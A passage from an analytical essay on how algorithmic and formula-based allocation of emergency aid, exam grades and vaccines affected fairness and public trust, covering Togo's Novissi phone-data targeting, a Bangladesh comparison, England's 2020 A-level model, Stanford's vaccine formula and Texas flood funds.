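Pathak and Schündeln (2022), in *Social Hierarchies and the Allocation of Development Aid*, do examine whether aid was distributed fairly. Local committees handed out emergency aid immediately after the earthquake, and the amount officially depended on the damage to a family's house. They compare families' aid with detailed records of their houses and the damage to test whether caste also made a difference. The paper covers how much aid each household received, but not whether the households that lost out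 protested or stopped trusting the state.

The evidence that unequal relief causes political unrest is very thin. Mehmood and Mobarak know which parts of East Pakistan got little relief, but not whether the government neglected those areas for reasons that would have led them to rebel anyway. De Juan and colleagues know how much aid Nepalese villages received, but the amount does not show whether the right families got it. A convincing study would need to measure what each household should have received, what it received and what its members then did politically.

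The two studies' findings also seem contradictory, since a lack of relief went with more rebellion in East Pakistan, while more aid went with more unrest in Nepal. Both may be right, because they measure different conflicts. Everyone in a district that gets no help has the same complaint against a distant government, whereas neighbors who do get help can compare what they received and are more likely to argue among themselves.

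## Togo: pandemic cash allocated by machine learning on phone records

Togo's pandemic cash program, Novissi, has unusually good data on who should have received aid and who did. In its rural phase, a machine-learning model chose recipients by their phone records, and the researchers who built the model published its errors. The model missed about half of the people it was supposed to find, but the government's other options would have missed more. The main studies of Novissi did not measure how the model's choices or errors affected trust in the government.

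### Cash for informal workers

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, confirmed its first COVID-19 cases in March 2020 and soon imposed lockdowns that stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its 2011 census had no data on wealth. But the government did have a voter list, updated in late 2019, that covered about 87% of adults and recorded where they lived and their self-reported occupations.

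Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language) began on 8 April 2020. People registered by dialing a code on any mobile phone and entering a few details, including their voter number. They qualified if they were registered to vote in Greater Lomé, the area around the capital, and had declared an informal occupation, such as hairdresser, tailor or taxi driver. For three months, women received about $22.50 a month and men about $20, paid into mobile money accounts. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports 4.4 million registration attempts on the first day. This phase paid roughly 510,000 people. According to the World Bank, 65% of them were women.

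The rule was quick to apply and easy to explain. The program's website listed the amounts, eligibility criteria and registration steps, according to the International Budget Partnership's *Closing the COVID Accountability Gap*. But the rule was bad at finding the poorest people. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* reports that about 59% of rural Togolese were poor, compared with 26.5% in towns and cities. When Aiken and colleagues simulated the rule in poor rural areas, it reached only 22% of the poorest people, compared with 30% for a random draw with the same number of grants.

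The rule did worse than chance at reaching the poorest people because Togo's poorest workers are farm workers, and it favored people in other trades. It was reasonable while the government's aim was to help people whom the lockdown had put out of work, since a hairdresser in Lomé with a closed shop may have lost more income than a farmer who was poorer to begin with. It became a poor fit only when the aim changed to helping the poorest.

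### Finding the poorest places and people

In the second half of 2020 the government decided to extend Novissi to the countryside, working with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units.

The program chose cantons using satellite images. Other researchers had already trained a model on household surveys from neighboring countries to estimate wealth from such images, and had published an estimate for every square of land 2.4 kilometers wide. Aiken and colleagues averaged these estimates within each canton, giving more weight to squares with more people. The resulting ranking was rough. Its correlation with household consumption in a Togolese survey was 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match.

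To rank people within the cantons, the researchers needed examples of poor and less poor phone users. In September 2020, interviewers from the national statistics institute surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone about their households and possessions. A proxy means test with 12 items turned the answers into an estimate of each person's daily consumption. The model learned to predict this estimate.

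Togo's two mobile operators supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile money, but not the content of messages. The researchers used these records to calculate about 1,000 features for each subscriber, such as the share of calls made at night, the number of different contacts and the districts where the person made calls. They then trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

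Novissi had enough money for 29% of the people who registered in the eligible cantons, so it paid those with the lowest estimated consumption, below $1.25 a day. Payments began in November 2020, at about $15.50 a month for women and $13 for men. By August 2021 the rural program had paid 138,589 people. Novissi's other phases had selected about 817,000 people using simpler rules based on occupation or place, so the phone model selected about one recipient in seven.

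The phone model predicted the results of a proxy means test, which is itself an imprecise estimate of poverty. The test explained about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version built only for rural areas explained 17% there. The correlation between the model's predictions and the test was 0.41, so the model captured about a sixth of the variation in test results.

Most of that correlation came from geography. A model that used only the locations of people's calls had a correlation of 0.35 with the test. People in the same village make many of their calls from the same places. The model may therefore have been weakest at telling neighbors apart, and neighbors are the people most likely to compare themselves with each other.

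### How accurate the model was

Aiken and colleagues simulated giving grants to 29% of the people in the phone survey and checked how many of the poorest 29%, according to the proxy means test, each method would reach.

| Method, in the 100 poorest cantons | AUC | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 0.70 | 53% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) first | 0.61 | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 0.64 | 61% |
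| Poorest cantons first | 0.59 | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 0.57 | 68% |
| Random draw | 0.50 | 70% |
| Informal workers first (the original rule) | 0.45 | 78% |

AUC, or "area under the curve", summarizes how well a method selects poor people across all possible budgets. With grants for 29% of people, the phone model selected 47% of the poorest 29% and about 22% of everyone else, whereas a random draw would select about 29% of both groups. Aiken and colleagues repeated this calculation for budgets covering 0% to 100% of people, each time counting the same percentage as poor. They then plotted the share of poor people selected against the share of others selected. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for perfect selection and 0.5 for a random draw.

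Because there were as many grants as people in the poorest 29%, each person in that group whom the model missed left a grant for someone outside it. The inclusion error was therefore also 53% of recipients. Most of the people included in error were still poor. About 76% of the people surveyed lived below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, as did 87% of those the model selected.

The high poverty rate also limited what any model could achieve. With grants for 29% of people and 76% below the poverty line, even perfect selection would have excluded about 62% of the poor. The phone model excluded 66%, and a random draw would have excluded 71%. The model therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement over a random draw, but the budget was too small to cover most poor people, as in Niger.

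The comparison may slightly overstate the phone model's accuracy, because the model relied heavily on location and a person's prefecture is also an important component of the proxy means test. However, the model also did fairly well in a simulated national program that used detailed data on actual consumption, missing 50% of the poorest, compared with 52% to 55% for the two geographic methods.

In the same national simulation, a proxy means test missed only 37% of the poorest. That is a best case, because the researchers built and evaluated the test on the same survey, and such tests become less accurate as they age. Togo could not have used one in 2020, because officials would have had to visit millions of people during a pandemic. The rule of paying farm workers first, which missed 48% nationally, is a more awkward comparison for the phone model. Anyone could have understood that rule and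 checked whether officials had followed it, although people would have had a reason to claim to be farm workers the next time.

The phone model also needed fresh data. With a model and phone records from just before the program, 51% of those selected were among the poorest 29%. (This test used only people with phone records from both periods, so the figure differs slightly from the 47% above.) The share fell to 46% when the model was about 18 months old, and to 44% when the phone records were old too. Choosing the poorest prefectures gave 43%, so an agency that reused an old model would have gained only 1 to 3 percentage points over that simpler method. Togo avoided the problem by running a new survey in two weeks, which a government facing a flood or a war might not manage.

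Even fresh data would not have shown who was going hungry. In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict Novissi applicants' food security and mental health from their phone records. These models performed much worse than those that predicted the proxy means test. Niger's formulas had a similar weakness.

### The people who never reached the model

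To get money from the rural program, a poor person needed a voter card, a phone and recent calls or texts for the model to analyze. They also had to try to register, succeed, and get a low enough score. Aiken and colleagues estimated how many people passed each step, first from separate sources and then by following the same group of phone users through the process. The last column below applies the percentages from the second method to 1,000 people from the poorest 29% of those surveyed.

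| Step | Share who pass, estimated separately | Remaining of 1,000 poor phone users |
|---|---|---|
| Has a voter card | 83–98% | 998 |
| Has a phone | 50–85% | (everyone surveyed had one) |
| Has used it recently | 72–97% | (everyone surveyed had) |
| Tries to register | 35–46% | 604 |
| Succeeds in registering | 72% | 475 |
| Selected by the model | 47% | 288 |

The percentages in the middle column can't be multiplied to find the share of the poorest people Novissi reached, because the barriers overlap. Someone without a voter card may well have no phone either, and the program can exclude that person only once. Multiplying 87%, 65%, 73%, 40%, 72% and 47% gives about 6%, which would mean that Novissi missed 94% of the poorest people in the places it was trying to help, but that result would be valid only if the barriers were independent.

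The last column doesn't have this problem because it counts the same people at each step. It shows that 29% of the poorest phone users passed all four steps, whereas multiplying the separate rates (87%, 40%, 72% and 47%) would give only 12%. Poor phone users were more likely to try to register than phone users in general (61% compared with 45%). The model also identified 61% of the poor people who had registered, compared with 47% of all poor phone users. One reason could be that the program sent text messages encouraging registration to people whom the model had scored as poor.

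This calculation excludes people without phones. In a 2018–19 survey, 50% of rural adults owned a phone and 77% of rural households had at least one. If people without phones were otherwise similar and received nothing, the program would have reached between 14% and 22% of the poorest rural people. The true figure could be higher, because phone ownership had grown by 2020 and people could use their own SIM card in a borrowed phone. It could also be lower, because households that gave interviewers no phone number consumed about $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

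Out of every 1,000 poor phone users, 712 missed out on the cash. Of these, 394 had a voter card but never tried to register, and 129 tried and failed. People who registered successfully needed four attempts on average, and the form required basic reading. The model rejected another 187, about a quarter of those who missed out, so a perfect model would still have left most of the 712 without the cash.

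The people the model rejected could matter politically out of proportion to their number. Those who registered but did not qualify received a text message saying they were not eligible at that time, so they knew they had been turned down. Someone who had never heard of the program would have had nothing to be angry about until a neighbor got paid. Rejected applicants could not have learned from the published criteria how the model had arrived at their score.

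Women were much less likely than men to be scored by the model. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Women made up 23% of respondents to the 2020 phone survey and 21% of those who passed every step, but 65% of recipients in the urban phase. The government set higher payments for women in both phases, but women without access to a phone could not collect them.

### What the fairness audit covered

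Aiken and colleagues checked whether the phone model treated people differently by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. One of their measures was demographic parity, which compares the share of a group that a method selects with the share that is truly among the poorest 29%. If 35% of a group is that poor and the method selects 30% of the group, the gap is 5 percentage points.

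For the other measure, the researchers ranked everyone by actual consumption and again by the model's prediction, then looked for groups the model consistently placed too high or too low. A group ranked as richer than it is will tend to miss out on aid, whatever the budget.

The model was not systematically more likely to exclude poor women by mistake than poor men, and it did not create significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, although accuracy differed slightly. No method achieved perfect parity, and geographic methods produced the largest gaps, presumably because ethnic groups are concentrated in different parts of Togo. Those gaps could be politically sensitive because ethnicity and region tend to correlate with support for the government there. An official who chose recipients by district might look partisan even when following an accurate poverty map.

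Demographic parity is a weak test by itself. It is calculated as

(people selected − people truly in need) / group size

and people selected correctly count in both totals, so they cancel out. What remains is the number wrongly included minus the number wrongly excluded. Suppose a group of 1,000 people contains 300 who are truly in need, and a method pays 300 others instead. The group has perfect parity, and not one person in need has received anything. The ranking measure helps guard against this, but it can also miss errors that cancel out.

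The audit also covered different people from those who applied for Novissi. The 2020 phone survey did not record all the necessary traits, so the researchers used the national survey from 2018 and 2019 and a model trained on it. Only 4,171 of the 6,171 households had given an active phone number and could be included, and the researchers used the sex and ethnicity of the household head. The data therefore include a widow who heads her household and has a phone, but not a married woman whose husband owns the only phone.

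An audit of the model could miss a large gap between the numbers of men and women paid. Among 100 rural men and 100 rural women who are equally poor, 71 of the men and 33 of the women would have a phone if ownership matched the survey. If the model selected 47% of the phone owners in each group, an audit of it would find no bias, but it would pay about 33 men and 16 women. To find the gap, an auditor would have to start from everyone in need, including people who never applied.

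### Phone records, surveys and neighbors in Bangladesh

Novissi's designers could not compare the phone model with selection by residents, because no villages ranked their own residents. A 2025 study by Aiken and colleagues made this comparison using a GiveDirectly program in southern Bangladesh. In early 2023, interviewers listed about 106,000 households in three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar, a poor area that hosts many Rohingya refugees. The program then paid 22,000 households about $300 each. For about 5,000 households, the researchers also measured consumption in detail, collected phone records with consent, and arranged for 12 to 25 residents of each neighborhood to rank the households there.

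The program had money for the poorest 21%, and the researchers calculated how many of those each method would find:

| Method, Bangladesh | AUC | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.82 | 48% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 0.75 | 58% |
| Phone model | 0.61 | 68% |
| Local choice | 0.58 | 74% |
| Random draw | 0.50 | 79% |

The phone model was more accurate than the residents, but it was much closer in accuracy to a random draw than to the proxy means test. It was also less accurate than in Togo. The study area in Bangladesh was small, which may have made location less useful for predicting poverty.

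Residents may have been answering a somewhat different question. The organizers asked them who had the lowest "socio-economic status". Residents were more likely than the formula to choose widows and widowers, as were residents in Indonesia. Villagers in Indonesia and Niger disagreed on satisfaction, which the table does not cover.

Exclusion for lack of a phone was a much smaller problem in Bangladesh than in Togo. Only 4% of surveyed households in Bangladesh had no phone, and they were not poorer on average than the others. Phone-based selection may therefore be fairer in some countries than in others, even if the models are equally good.

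The case for phone records in Bangladesh depends on cost. A proxy means test requires an interviewer to visit every household, including those that will get nothing, and paying for these visits leaves less money for grants. Once the model exists, phone records cost much less per household, so they suit national programs that screen many households on a small budget.

The error rates allow a rough estimate of where the balance lies. In Bangladesh, 52% of the grants given by proxy means test would go to the poorest 21%, compared with 32% of those given by phone model. If the visits use up a share *s* of the budget and phone selection costs nothing, the two methods deliver the same amount to the poorest when

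0.52 × (1 − *s*) = 0.32

which gives an *s* of about 38%. If a visit cost $5 (an invented figure), the phone model would do better in any program with less than about $13 to give away per household screened. The Bangladeshi program gave away about $62, so at that price the visits would have been worth paying for. Aiken and colleagues' own calculation is more thorough, because it also counts how poor the people are whom each method misses.

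Neither calculation includes the value of trust. A visit lets people tell an interviewer about their circumstances, which is one of the things Tyler found made people think a procedure was fair. If the cheaper method causes more anger over the list, handling complaints could use up some of the savings.

### Evidence on trust in Togo

The program helped people, though the effects were small, as one might expect from payments of about $14 a month. Aiken and colleagues randomly assigned 49,083 eligible registrants either to receive payments immediately or to wait until June 2021, and a phone survey in May 2021 reached about 9,500 of them. They found that the payments improved food security by 0.06 standard deviations, mental health by 0.07 and people's view of their own economic status by 0.04.

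None of the evaluation's seven main outcomes concerned trust in the government or its right to choose recipients. Asking both groups about this would have shown whether getting the money changed people's view of the government. Researchers could also have compared people just above and just below the $1.25 cut-off, as in the study of Uruguay's emergency payments.

The closest thing to evidence on attitudes comes from Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*. They interviewed 124 people in rural Togo between 2021 and 2023 and asked 32 of them, in three villages, about privacy. Fifteen of the 32 had received Novissi payments, 13 had registered without being paid and 4 had not registered. The villagers worried mainly about what people close to them might learn. Fourteen mentioned the shame of others finding out they were short of money, and nine feared jealousy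 if others knew they were doing well. Several men and women did not want their spouse to know how much they had.

Most of them were much less concerned about the government. One woman had once been unable to feed her family for three days and had told only her brother-in-law. She said she would not be ashamed if the government knew, because officials "are not here so they won't talk about you" and might be able to help. A 60-year-old man objected that anyone with a phone had "nowhere to hide", but his view was unusual.

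The researchers also described possible government uses of phone records to 13 of the villagers. They generally approved of using the records to give money to the poorest, and disapproved of using them to force poor people to work. But 10 of the 13 pointed out ways the records could be wrong. One woman said the money in somebody's mobile account might belong to another person. They objected to mistakes rather than surveillance, so proof that a model is accurate might reassure them more than a promise to protect their data.

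These interviews cannot show whether people accepted the program's decisions. The questions were about privacy, and in most interviews the interviewer did not mention Novissi unless the villager brought it up. Many participants initially thought the interviewers worked for Novissi, and local development committees had helped recruit the participants, so some may have been reluctant to criticize the government.

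The villagers' worries suggest that privacy is one advantage of phone-based selection. A score and a payment sent to a phone reveal much less of what these people wanted to hide from each other than a public meeting that ranks households from richest to poorest. Mobile payments may therefore reduce the kind of resentment that payments to better-off neighbors seem to have caused in Indonesia, but they would also make it harder for a village to spot and report mistakes.

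Togo did see public anger over pandemic money in early 2023, but for a different reason. The Court of Auditors had published a report that found significant irregularities in the management of the national COVID-19 fund. Africanews' *Togo in uproar* (2023) described outrage on social media and calls from opposition figures for the president to act. One politician, Nathaniel Olympio, calculated that the irregularities affected more than 21% of the fund, according to Global Voices' *Reports on COVID fund management show scale of corruption in Africa* (2023). The government denied any wrongdoing and argued, in Africanews' *Togo's COVID-19 fund scandal* (2023), that an ineligible expense could result from the extreme urgency of the crisis and did not mean the spending was fictitious.

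The anger was about the fund as a whole, not how a model chose rural recipients. It is also weak evidence about legitimacy, because social media posts and opposition statements don't show how many people changed their minds about the government. Rural people without phones, whom Novissi was most likely to miss, were probably also the least likely to argue online.

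## England and Stanford: exam grades and vaccines allocated by algorithm in 2020

Protests in England in August 2020 and at Stanford University's hospital in California that December were about the algorithms themselves, unlike the anger over Togo's pandemic fund. The authorities abandoned both algorithms within days. England's set the exam grades that decide university places, and Stanford's ranked hospital staff for a vaccine. England's adjusted tables of past results and Stanford's added up points, so neither was machine learning in the modern sense.

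### How the exam model worked

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer exams, including A-levels, which students in England take at 18 to get into university. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the overall results similar to those of earlier years as far as possible.

For every subject, teachers submitted each student's most likely grade and a ranking of the students. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting grades. The predicted grades were generous, and would have raised the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day.

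Except in small classes, the model ignored the predicted grades and used only the rankings. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the calculation. For each grade, the model started from the share of a school's recent students in that subject who had achieved it or better. It then adjusted this share if the current students had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams students take at 16:

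predicted share = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

*c* is the past share, *p* is the share expected from the school's past students, and *q* is the share expected from its current ones. Both expected shares are based on national patterns linking GCSE results to A-level grades. *r* is the proportion of students with usable GCSE results, so the adjustment shrinks when many results are missing.

One of Ofqual's examples is a class of 35. Of the school's previous 89 students, 17 got an A or better, so *c* is 19.1%. With *p* at 18.8%, *q* at 22.5% and *r* at 0.89, the predicted share is 22.4%, or eight students, so the top eight in the teacher's ranking get an A or better. Four of the 89 had failed, and the same calculation gives the current class one fail, which goes to the student ranked last.

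Suppose the teacher had predicted twelve As and no fails. The students ranked ninth to twelfth would still get a B and the last student would still fail, however well they had worked. Their own GCSE results would not change their grades, because the model used those results only to describe the group. A final step moved some borderline students up or down a grade to bring national results closer to the statistical prediction for each subject.

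Suppose a class of three is at a school that had entered only five students for the subject in the previous three years. If the teacher predicts an A for all three, they all get one. The model measured class size with the harmonic mean of these two numbers, an average that stays close to the smaller one. Here it is 2 / (1/3 + 1/5) = 3.75. The model used the teacher's grades unchanged when this figure was below 5, ignored them when it was above 15, and blended them with its own grades in between, with equal weights at 10.

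There was a sound statistical reason for this. In a class of three, each student is a third of the distribution, and the results of five earlier students are very weak evidence of how these three will do. But if teachers of small classes were as optimistic as other teachers, their students benefited from that optimism while students in large classes did not. Ofqual foresaw this and could have kept national results level by marking large classes down further, but decided that would be worse.

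The bonus varied by subject. In Latin, 72% of schools had small classes, and the share of grades at A or above was almost 20 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction. In psychology, where 8% of schools had small classes, the share was only 0.5 points higher.

### Who gained and who lost

The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged. Most of the reductions were by a single grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. Most students take three subjects, so the share of students who had at least one grade lowered was probably well above 39%.

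| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 model | Gain in points | Gain relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | 4.7 | 11% |
| Comprehensive (non-selective state schools) | 19.8% | 21.8% | 2.0 | 10% |
| Academies (state schools outside council control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | 1.7 | 7% |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | 1.2 | 3% |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | 0.3 | 1% |

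Results at every type of school were better than in 2019, but students compared their grades with what their teachers had predicted. Their expectations mattered more than their actual results, as with the American airmen who resented the promotion system despite being promoted quickly.

Private schools gained the most in percentage points, probably because they have smaller classes and more students in subjects such as Latin. In proportion to their 2019 results, however, comprehensives gained about as much. The colleges, which tend to have large classes, had more reason to complain.

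Ofqual checked whether gaps between groups of students, such as boys and girls, had stayed much as they were in 2018 and 2019, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. The check was reasonable, but it couldn't detect the unfairness that upset people most. An excellent student at a school with poor past results could lose two grades without changing any of those gaps. Ofqual had also decided that the model should not account for a school's improvement over time, so students at a fast-improving school could lose out.

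When Ofqual tried the model on 2019 data, more than 90% of predictions, excluding those for very small classes, were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 subjects. An error of one grade, though statistically small, can mean that a student who needs an A loses a university place.

### The reversal and its costs

Students received their grades on 13 August 2020. Ofqual had already released a film and factsheet about the model but withheld the precise details until results day, according to its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020). In a consultation that spring, 89% of respondents had agreed with the model's aims, but support for a principle evidently does not prevent objections once people see how it affects them.

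Students demonstrated in London and elsewhere, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's.

Nobody's grade fell, but students whose teachers had predicted cautiously lost out because they now competed for university places with students whose teachers had been generous. The model's main purpose had been to prevent this. Students with cautious teachers did not protest, and most could not have known they had reason to, because they would have had to compare their teacher's strictness with that of teachers at thousands of other schools.

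Universities had already begun to fill places using the first set of grades, and now had more qualified applicants than they had planned for. They may also have lost some confidence in the grades. Ofqual's *Perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and other qualifications* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents from universities and colleges agreed in late 2020 that A-level standards stay the same from year to year. The figure fell to 41% and then 40% in the next two surveys, before recovering to 51% in late 2025. But teachers set the grades again in 2021, so 2020 was probably not the only cause of the drop.

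Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, left on 25 August, eight days after the reversal.

### Trust before, during and after

In YouGov's *Do you think the UK government have handled the situation* (2020), conducted on the day of the reversal, 75% of 2,384 British adults said the government had handled the results badly, and 6% said well. Respondents were judging the government's competence, and the political damage was limited. Walker (2020), in *How much has the A-level debacle damaged the Conservatives?*, noted that approval of the government had fallen to its lowest level of the year but was still higher than before the 2019 election, which the government had won.

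Any longer-term damage to public trust is hard to separate from the effects of the pandemic. *The UK government's handling of the coronavirus crisis* (King's College London, 2020) found that the share of people who did not trust the government to control the virus rose from 28% in April to 57% in November. The exam results can explain at most part of that rise.

Before the crisis, 82% of respondents to Ofqual's annual survey agreed that A-levels were trusted qualifications, according to Education Business' *Ofqual releases latest perceptions of qualifications* (2020). In November and December 2020, 82% still agreed for A-levels in general, but only 29% agreed for that year's A-levels, according to Ofqual's *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021). Among people who knew about the appeals process, 30% thought it had been fair in 2020, compared with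 47% who thought it was fair in general. By late 2025, 87% of respondents trusted A-levels.

Respondents thus seem to have treated 2020 as an exception. General trust among young people, the group most directly affected, fell from 86% to 80% at first but had reached 89% by 2025.

The 29% can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. The interviewers had reminded people that students ended up with the higher of two grades, so respondents were judging the whole episode, including the reversal. When teachers set the grades in 2021 without a national model, trust in that year's A-levels was only 32%, according to Schools Week's *Understanding of exams plummets after switch to teacher grades* (2022). This may mean that people mainly distrusted grades awarded without exams.

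None of these surveys included a question about whether Ofqual had the right to set grades, which would have been the best measure of its legitimacy. People may still trust a qualification even if they have lost faith in the regulator.

### Stanford's points formula

In December 2020, Stanford's hospital had 5,000 doses for its first round of vaccinations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 91* describes a formula that gave each staff member up to 3.48 points based on age, job and California's public health guidelines. Staff with more points were presumably vaccinated earlier.

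The formula had three job-based measures, according to BigDATAwire (2020). Two of them, the prevalence of COVID-19 and the share of positive tests in a person's role and department, are almost the same. The third was the role's share of all tests at the hospital, which partly reflects how many people hold that job and how often they get tested. None of the three directly measured whether someone treated COVID-19 patients.

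Residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, often did treat them. But residents are mostly young, which cost them points for age. The formula also, in effect, treated missing information as an absence of risk. Residents told Palo Alto Online (*Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2020) that because they rotate between departments, they had no assigned "location" and got zero points for it.

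Giving points for age was defensible, since older people are much more likely to die of COVID-19. But the hospital also wanted to protect those most likely to catch the disease, and the missing location made residents appear to be at low risk of infection as well as death.

Only seven of more than 1,300 residents made the list. Administrators and doctors who saw patients remotely were ahead of them. That week, the hospital had asked residents to volunteer for extra work in intensive care, according to Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*.

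Residents said they had raised the problem with the hospital's vaccine task force and that it had not changed the list. On the night of Thursday 17 December, the chief residents wrote to the hospital's leaders. Residents protested with signs on Friday morning, and Stanford apologized the same day (Michigan Public, 2020). Stanford then dropped the formula and gave residents more doses, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*.

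Other hospitals in the region used a simpler rule. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that the University of California's hospital in San Francisco gave priority to the staff who had the most contact with patients, including janitors. Staff in any job could understand that rule and check whether it was followed. Even with its formula, Stanford could have found the error by counting the residents on the list before releasing it.

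### Blaming the algorithm

Stanford's leaders first told residents that an algorithm had assigned the doses. An internal email said that the algorithm had "failed to prioritize house staff", meaning residents (quoted from The Washington Post in Flicker Fusion's *Stanford hospital de-prioritized front-line staff for Covid vaccinations*). That was true, but people at the hospital had chosen which factors earned points and had approved the result.

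The chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, came closer to accepting responsibility. In an email quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford 'neglecting its front-line workers' in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020), Sehgal apologized for "several unintended missteps" but also referred to a "perceived lack of priority" for residents. The word "perceived" is odd, because residents had only seven of the 5,000 places.

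In England, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm" later that August. In October 2025 he told the public inquiry into the pandemic that the algorithm had not worked, BBC News reported. But the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had asked for results close to those of earlier years, and the model largely produced them. Ministers could have accepted higher grades from the start.

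Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools, told the inquiry that he had warned Williamson before the results came out that the model would be seriously unfair to hundreds of thousands of young people. Coles said Williamson replied that he might be right but that it was too late to do anything. Williamson did not recall saying this and blamed "groupthink" across the UK, according to the education magazine Tes.

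Blaming the algorithm doesn't seem to have protected anyone for long. Three-quarters of the public said the government had handled the results badly, and Stanford's residents demanded answers from their leaders. In Indonesia, people angry about a national formula had blamed village heads. Teachers in England were in a similar position because they had supplied the rankings, but students could find out that the national model had lowered the grades their teachers predicted.

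### Why these protests succeeded so quickly

Both groups could see that they had lost out, and roughly why. A student who expected an A and got a C did not need statistics to see the loss, and residents needed to know only that seven of the 1,300 of them were on the list. Students got their results on the same morning, and residents learned about the list within a day or two, so people who might have blamed bad luck quickly found thousands of other students, or hundreds of other residents, in the same position.

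The students and residents also knew whom to pressure. Students went to the Department for Education, and residents worked in the same buildings as the people who drew up the list. Chief residents already had a council that could write a letter for all of them, which fits Gurr's later view that political action depends on organization. Reporters were interested in both stories. The residents also had influence because the hospital needed them for the coming winter.

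It probably mattered just as much that giving in was easy. The government could raise hundreds of thousands of grades without finding money for them or lowering anybody else's. Stanford expected more vaccine within a week, so it was asking others to wait only a little longer. An agency with a fixed cash budget cannot give in as easily, because every family it adds leaves less money for the others. These two cases therefore probably make protest look more effective than it would be against most aid programs.

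The England and Stanford cases are also famous because the protests worked, and two successes are not enough to establish which condition was necessary. In Indonesia in 2005, many villagers lost out and the list was visible, but the village head they complained to had no power to change the cut-off.

People who never learn that a system has passed them over are in the weakest position. The many poor phone users in Togo who never tried to register received no rejection message, and nothing brought them together. Students in England whose teachers graded cautiously were better off but equally unaware. An institution that judged its fairness by the number of complaints would have corrected the errors affecting Stanford's doctors and missed both groups.

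### Do people object more to algorithms than to officials?

The protests can't show whether people would have accepted the same decisions from a person, but researchers can test this in experiments by describing one decision and varying only who made it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes one such online experiment, which Min Kyung Lee published in 2018. For mechanical tasks such as scheduling work, Americans judged algorithms and human managers to be about equally fair. For tasks that seemed to need human judgment, such as hiring or evaluating someone's work, they judged algorithms to be less fair and reacted to them more negatively.

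Predicting a student's grade is closer to evaluating work, while ordering staff for vaccination is closer to scheduling. Lee's findings therefore suggest that the English model should have met more resistance than Stanford's simply for being an algorithm. But the Stanford residents also objected strongly, so a bad enough result can apparently matter more than the type of task. The review also notes that research on how fair people find algorithms comes almost entirely from Western democracies, which limits how well it applies to most emergency aid.

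People's judgments of an algorithm's fairness seem to depend heavily on what the algorithm does. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, one on hiring and one on bail, with about 590 people each. Participants rated an algorithm that was described as fair, as favoring a disadvantaged group, or as discriminatory, or that had no such description. The type of algorithm accounted for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail (partial eta squared of 0.19 and 0.24), both large effects by the usual conventions. People rated the discriminatory algorithm worst and preferred the fair one to the one without a description.

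These experiments didn't compare algorithms with human decision-makers, so they don't show that people would prefer a fair algorithm to a fair official. Participants also learned from the description whether the algorithm discriminated, whereas English students had to work out for themselves what the model had done.

The field experiments in Indonesia and Niger are better evidence about aid because people actually gained or lost money, but their results conflict. Indonesians preferred their neighbors' choices to a formula's. In Niger, where many villagers suspected committee members of favoring themselves, people who got nothing slightly preferred a formula. English students had less reason to suspect their teachers, whose predictions were mostly generous, and they wanted to get rid of the model when it overrode those predictions.

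## Texas: hurricane recovery money distributed by a scoring formula

In May 2021, Texas used a scoring formula to distribute a $1 billion flood fund and awarded Houston nothing. Reviewers filled in a table of points for each application, without machine learning. Within a week of the decision, local politicians won a promise of $750 million for the surrounding county. A civil rights complaint about the formula lasted more than four years and ended with the federal government withdrawing its own findings.

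### How the contest worked

Hurricane Harvey hit Texas in August 2017 and damaged about 300,000 homes, half of them in Harris County, which contains most of Houston. Two years later the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) granted the state $4.3 billion for mitigation, meaning drains, flood basins and other projects that reduce damage from future storms, though people often call it recovery money. A state agency, the Texas General Land Office, decided to distribute about half of it through a competition between local governments, in two rounds of roughly $1 billion each.

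Applications needed at least 65 points out of 105. HUD's *Letter Finding Noncompliance with Title VI and Section 109* (2022) lists the criteria:

| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project mainly serves people with low or moderate incomes | 20 |
| Applicant's management capacity | 15 |
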